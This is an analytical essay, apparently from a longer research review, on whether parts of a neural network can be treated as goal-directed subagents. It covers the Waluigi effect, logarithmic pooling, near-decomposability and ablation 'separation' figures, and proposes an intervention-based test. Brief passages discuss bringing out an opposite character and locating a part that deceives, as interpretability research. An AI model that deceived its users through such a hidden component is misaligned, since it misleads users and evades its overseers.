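Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful, for example, can make it easier to get the model to play the opposite character. The effect is named after the evil counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Suppose someone increases the weight of a benevolent subagent by more than a certain amount, while the model's overall behaviour has to stay close to what it was. In the theory, other subagents that pull in the benevolent direction must then lose weight, or a subagent that pulls the opposite way must gain it. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for the same small change to the model, first bringing out the opposite character and then suppressing it reduces harmful outputs more than strengthening the benevolent one alone.

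None of this requires separable parts. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability is the logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents, from two upwards. A fair coin, for example, is the equal-weight pool of a subagent that gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another that gives tails 0.8, because √(0.8 × 0.2) is the same for both sides. It is also the pool of a similar pair with 0.9 in place of 0.8, and examining the coin could not show which pair is right. Requiring unanimity excludes these pairs, because a coin has only two outcomes, but it still does not require separable parts. A network that ignored its input and always gave the three outcomes in the table the probabilities 0.9375, 0.03125 and 0.03125 would divide into two subagents that both gain, although it would contain only three fixed numbers.

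Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the subagents need not be identifiable as a particular circuit or persona inside a model, and that names such as Luigi are heuristic labels for components of the probability model. Their theory therefore does not assume that a goal must belong to a part with a boundary. However, it cannot be used to determine which weights to delete, or whether one subagent rather than another produced a particular lie.

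The theory can still describe separable parts if someone finds them by other means. A language model's last step turns a score for each token into a probability, and pooling distributions logarithmically is the same as taking a weighted sum of their scores. If two modules each added their own contribution to the scores, one could treat each contribution as a subagent and calculate whether both gain from the combination. But many different divisions give the same total scores, just as many different pairs of learners fit the arbitrator's sums in Q-decomposition. Evidence for a particular division would have to come from inside the network.

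## How much separation the attribution of goals requires

Few parts of a trained network are completely separate from the rest or completely entangled with it, so separation is a matter of degree. Philosophers faced the same issue when defining mental modules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor listed nine features, such as fast processing and limited access to outside information, and called a system modular if it has most of them "to some interesting extent".

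People who discuss subagents disagree about how much separation a part needs before it makes sense to credit it with a goal. Some require that the parts interact only weakly. Others accept separable directions in activation space, and some think drawing a boundary around any group of layers is enough. Sceptics think talking about subagents is of little use, however separate the parts are.

### Parts that interact weakly

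The strictest requirement is near-decomposability, Simon's condition that interactions between parts are weak compared with interactions within them. Predicting a part's behaviour from its goal requires knowing its information and its options. If signals from elsewhere keep changing the part's state, predicting its behaviour also requires modelling everything that sends those signals, and then we might as well treat the whole network as the agent.

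One could object that agents are rarely isolated. A chess player responds to every move the opponent makes, but is still easy to treat as a separate agent because the opponent's influence can be described briefly, as one of a few dozen legal moves. A part of a network with strong links to the rest might therefore count as an agent if those links carried only a few kinds of message.

Judging the strength of an interaction by the size of the weights is also risky. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that Simon's 1962 paper left out non-linear systems, in which small differences can grow into large ones, making the influences of connected subsystems harder to disentangle. Neural networks are non-linear. Suppose a unit receives 5 from one neighbour in its own group and −4.99 from another, so that its activation is 0.01. A signal of −0.02 from outside the group turns it off. If later layers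 multiply the activation by a thousand, that signal changes the result from 10 to 0.

*Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) presents a research project on how to measure modularity and what produces it. One idea is to measure how much information passes between parts. If a unit registers only whether a signal is above zero, and the signal is above zero on half of all inputs, the unit gets one bit per input, however large the signal is. If the signal is above zero on nine inputs out of ten, the unit gets about 0.47 bits per input.

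Two parts of a network can share information without being linked. For example, a network might count the ducks and the shadows in a picture by two independent computations. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the counts will be correlated although no signal passes between the two computations. The proposed test is therefore to set one part's activations to values that do not fit the current picture and measure how the other part responds. Near-decomposability then becomes a claim about the effects of interventions, which can be tested even if the weights look tangled.

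### Separable directions

A weaker requirement is that a part have its own directions in activation space. Saha and colleagues removed directions for one decision and left another almost unharmed, although the same units carried both signals. For deleting a subagent or finding out what it contributes, it shouldn't matter whether its signals line up with single units.

The usual reply is that a network may contain information without using it. Armstrong and colleagues could read the academic subject of a question from a model's activations, but removing the neurons chosen for a subject did not consistently harm that subject alone. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they removed individual neurons, and a subject might still have a removable direction that runs across many neurons. Settling the matter would require deleting that direction and measuring the damage.

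A more serious difficulty is that a direction only holds a signal. Pursuing a goal also requires using that signal to choose outputs, which happens in the weights. Two directions can be perfectly separate in one layer and feed the same weights in the next. Separable directions are enough to support the claim that some information can be deleted without harming other functions, but the claim that a part pursues a goal also needs evidence that the part has its own machinery for acting on the information.

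### A boundary around any layers

Some proponents of shard theory, an account of how values form in people and other learning systems, argue that attributing goals to part of a network requires no special boundary. People normally call a three-layer transformer trained by reinforcement learning one agent, but they could also call it three agents that pass messages to one another. Training would go the same way, because the weight updates don't depend on how anyone groups the weights.

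The argument continues with an extreme case in which a network is rewarded for manipulating people, solving mathematics problems and helping people, each layer can do only one of these, and each reward changes only the layer responsible for it. Rewards for manipulation then never change the mathematics layer, so it cannot come to value manipulation. The network's behaviour would be a compromise between three agents with different values.

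The different values in this example come from the specialised layers and the selective updates, which are both forms of separation, rather than from the freedom to redraw boundaries. In the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms, one reward scales the adjustments to every layer, so all three layers learn from all three rewards unless something else keeps them apart. The proponents acknowledge that real specialisation is much less strict than in the example. They expect a continuous range of possible internal agents, with some regions denser than others.

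If any way of drawing boundaries were as good as any other, the number of agents would be arbitrary. There are five ways to sort three layers into groups and 115,975 ways to sort ten. It would be no more correct to say that a network consists of three agents than to say that it consists of one or ten.

Lee and colleagues' theory treats subagents as probability distributions and requires no boundaries between them. It expresses a subagent's gain from joining a group as a covariance between how much the subagent values each outcome and how much joining changes that outcome's probability. A subagent gains if the outcomes it values tend to become more likely. The calculation uses only probabilities and values, so it can show whether a proposed set of subagents would benefit from combining but not whether the network keeps them separate.

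### Doubts about subagents at any degree

Sceptics object to the whole project, partly because they think even the human mind is poorly described as a composite of agents. They say this idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that one can model a mind this way but the model explains little. They expect the same to be true of future AI systems built on language models, whose components will differ in their abilities and tendencies without being much like agents.

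Researchers on the other side want a mathematical theory of hierarchical agency, meaning agents composed of other agents. They point out that it helps to attribute goals both to a company and to its departments, and both to a state and to its citizens. Their informal test, which comes from Dennett, is whether treating the collective as an agent helps to predict its behavior. They admit that they cannot yet say what turns a collection of agents into a larger agent.

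The examples don't carry over easily to neural networks. We would regard the members of a company as agents even if the company did not exist, whereas nobody has independent grounds for regarding a group of units as an agent. But the sceptics' claim is also too general. Some agents consist of learners with separate rewards, and describing these learners as subagents predicts things that a description of the whole gets wrong. Whether the same is true of ordinary networks is an empirical question.

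### Published damage on one scale

Ablation experiments give some idea of how separate the parts of real networks are. To compare them, one can calculate

separation = 1 − (damage to other functions)/(damage to the part's own function).

The result is 1 if removing a part harms only its own function, 0 if it harms other functions just as much, and negative if it harms them more. The first five rows of the table are for the neurons that Han and colleagues selected, and the last row is for the small recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues.

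| Part removed | Separation |
|---|---|
| Neurons for a cognitive domain, all pairs of tasks | 0.90 |
| Neurons for language | 0.98 |
| Neurons for formal reasoning | 0.91 |
| Neurons for physical reasoning | 0.74 |
| Neurons for social reasoning | 0.75 |
| Neurons for a human language or code, Armstrong and colleagues | 0.97 or more |
| Neurons for an academic subject, Armstrong and colleagues | at most 0.58 |
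| Directions for judging motion, Saha and colleagues | 0.90 |

The figure for social reasoning is shaky. It compares the damage that the social neurons do to social tasks with the damage they do to other tasks. The figure falls to 0.53 if the comparison is instead with the damage that other domains' neurons do to social tasks. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The figure for academic subjects comes from Armstrong and colleagues' statement that, in every model, the damage to the matching subject was at most 2.4 times the damage to the others. Their averages contradict this. The damage to the matching subject was at least 0.121 in every model, and the damage to other subjects was only 0.031 in the model where it was lowest. The ratio in that model must be at least 3.9, which gives a separation of at least 0.74. In the model with the most damage to other subjects, the separation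 is between 0.37 and 0.58. Academic subjects may thus be about as separate as physical reasoning in one model and much less separate in another.

#### Why the figures are not strictly comparable

The measured separation depends heavily on how many neurons are removed. When Han and colleagues varied the number in Qwen2.5-32B, the separation, with the four domains weighted equally, fell from 0.92 when they removed 0.05% of the neurons to 0.89 at 0.1%, 0.79 at 1% and 0.61 at 5%. Armstrong and colleagues removed 2% for each domain, while Han and colleagues normally removed 0.1%, so comparing their results favours Han and colleagues.

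The measured separation also depends on the replacement values. In the same model, the separation for physical reasoning was 0.76 with activations that pointed to the wrong answer, 0.84 with zeros and 0.67 with averages. With zeros, the social-reasoning neurons had a separation of 0.60, but removing them lowered accuracy on social tasks by only 1.5 points. The separation scale does not measure how much a part matters.

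Armstrong and colleagues also subtract the damage that random neurons do, which Han and colleagues do not. Suppose removing a part causes 20 points of damage to its own function and 5 to others, and removing random neurons causes 4 points to each. Subtracting the random damage leaves 16 points and 1 point, which raises the separation from 0.75 to 0.94. The two studies also define a part's own function differently. Han and colleagues use a harder test, because they never test a set of neurons on the task they used to select it, only on other tasks in the same domain.

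The units of measurement differ as well. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the damage to any function cannot exceed the model's starting accuracy. The loss that Armstrong and colleagues measure for languages can rise without limit. It can also fall, as it did in two of their models when they removed neurons for other languages. That would put the separation slightly above 1, but the table gives 0.97 for these cases because it ignores the sign.

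Finally, the scale leaves out whatever all functions share. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that stay highly active across many different tasks. If two supposed subagents both use such neurons, they can look well separated even though neither could work without them.

No degree of separation is enough to show that part of a network has a goal. The language neurons have a separation close to 1 but, like Fodor's parser, show no sign of a goal. Low separation might still count against attributing a goal to a part. For example, if removing a part thought to deceive damages honest answers half as much as deceptive ones, its separation is 0.5, and it would be misleading to say that one part deceives while another tells the truth.

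### Why a distant goal needs weaker links

The damage figures measure the effect of removing a part, not how long the part can stay independent when it is present. To reach a goal that takes many steps, the part must keep pursuing that goal while the rest of the network influences it.

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why this is demanding. Suppose that at every step a part keeps 90% of its state free of outside influence. After n steps, the share still free is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% after ten steps and about 0.5% after fifty. To keep 90% free for ten steps, the part could lose only about 1% per step. For a hundred steps, it could lose only about 0.1% per step.

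A part that parses a phrase in one pass through the network can therefore tolerate links that would soon disrupt a part that has to keep a plan for the next hundred moves. In Simon's building, good walls let a room keep its own temperature for a day, but not for a month. Béna and Goodman found the same problem over a much shorter time, when modules with many connections between them lost their specialisation as soon as they began to communicate.

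The calculation assumes that nothing reverses the changes that outside influence makes, but a real part could often recover from them. A goal stored in the weights stays the same however much the activations change. The Sokoban player rereads the targets from every picture, so a disturbance to its record of them hardly matters. A transformer can use the activations it computed for earlier tokens, which later tokens do not alter. A part that can recover could have strong links to the rest of the network and still pursue a distant goal, but one would have to show that it returns to its goal after a disturbance.

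Outside influence could also be more harmful than in the calculation. If another part always pushes in the same direction, a small influence can change the outcome long before it replaces most of the state. How weak the links must be therefore depends on how far away the goal is, whether the part can recover, and whether disturbances cancel out.

### A test for dividing a network

It makes sense to divide a network into subagents if a model of interacting parts predicts its behaviour under new interventions better than an equally complex model of the whole. This is a better test than a fixed degree of separation, because no single degree is right for every purpose.

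The interventions have to be new because many models fit ordinary behaviour equally well. The models have to be equally complex so that one with more parts doesn't fit better just because it has more adjustable parameters. *Modularity maximization considered harmful* describes a similar problem in finding groups in a graph. Algorithms that maximise Q, the usual modularity score, find groups that reflect chance. They also miss real groups, because they cannot find more than √(2E) groups in a connected graph with E connections. In an example with 30 groups, maximising Q found only 18, whereas fitting a statistical model of how the connections arose recovered the true structure.

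A model of a network's parts compares better with a model of the whole if the network is nearly decomposable. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, a summary of Simon's paper, notes that nearly decomposable systems are highly redundant and so can be described briefly. If the parts hardly interact, a model of them needs few parameters for the links between them. Strong interactions require many more, which a model of the whole can instead use to fit the behaviour directly.

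#### A case where the division wins

The agent with one learner for food and one for water illustrates the test. If each learner assumes it will choose all later actions itself, the agent waits forever. A model that treats the whole agent as maximising total reward uses the same three numbers (1 for food, 0.8 for water and 0.9 for each step of delay), but wrongly predicts that the agent takes the food at once.

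Adding a small reward for waiting would let the model of the whole predict the ordinary behaviour too. If waiting were worth 0.2 per step, waiting forever would be worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, more than the food. But suppose we lower the value of water to 0.1 and let the learners update their estimates. In the model of the parts, waiting is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.99, slightly less than the food, so the agent should stop waiting and eat. The amended model of the whole predicts that it keeps waiting. The agent eats, as the model of the parts predicts, and that model has fewer adjustable numbers.

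#### An experiment on a trained agent

The maze agents of Brown and Young would be a good place to apply the test to a network that nobody built out of subagents. Some of them learned to reach one object and then another, such as a diamond and a cross, and a single ranking of 24 objects predicted about nine out of ten of their choices in new pairs. That ranking is a ready-made model of the whole. The experiment could go as follows:

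1. Look for two candidate parts, one whose removal makes the agent neglect diamonds and another whose removal makes it neglect crosses.
2. Build a model with a ranking for each part and a rule for combining them, using no more than 24 adjustable numbers in total.
3. Fit both models to the agent's ordinary choices and to a few interventions.
4. Make new interventions. For example, give only the diamond part the activations from a maze in which the diamond is somewhere else, then mislead both parts at once.
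5. Compare the probabilities that the two models gave to what the agent actually did, and repeat the comparison with random divisions of the same size.

If the agent has two seekers, misleading one should not weaken the other's pull towards the cross. If it has one ranking and one record of where things are, falsifying any part of that record should affect its choices in the same way as moving the object. Even if the two-part model predicted the agent's choices clearly better, that would justify only dividing the agent into two parts. The parts would count as subagents only if predictions also got worse when each part's goal was replaced with a fixed rule.

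#### Experiments that come close

Han and colleagues come closest in a large language model. They took their four domains from research on the brain, not from the damage they measured, so the division predicted what interventions would do. Measurements over 2,070 pairs of tasks confirmed that damage was greater within domains. The division also separated large from small damage better than almost all of 10,000 random assignments of tasks to domains, except in social reasoning. The pattern of damage recurred across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 between pairs of models.

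This comparison is between the four domains and other divisions of the same size, and it leaves out models without divisions, such as one where the damage depends only on how fragile a task is and how influential the removed neurons are in general. Such a model would probably do badly on the language tasks, which lose a lot when their own neurons are removed and almost nothing otherwise. It might do nearly as well as the four domains on the social tasks. The experiment also tests abilities, so it could justify dividing a network into a language part and a reasoning part without showing that either has a goal.

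Armstrong and colleagues found evidence against their own division of neurons into groups for English, Spanish, Chinese and code. In all three models, mathematics problems written in English depended more on the code neurons than on the English neurons, which would not be expected if each group served only its own kind of text. The groups could be damaged separately, but their labels were a poor guide to which neurons the mathematics problems depended on.
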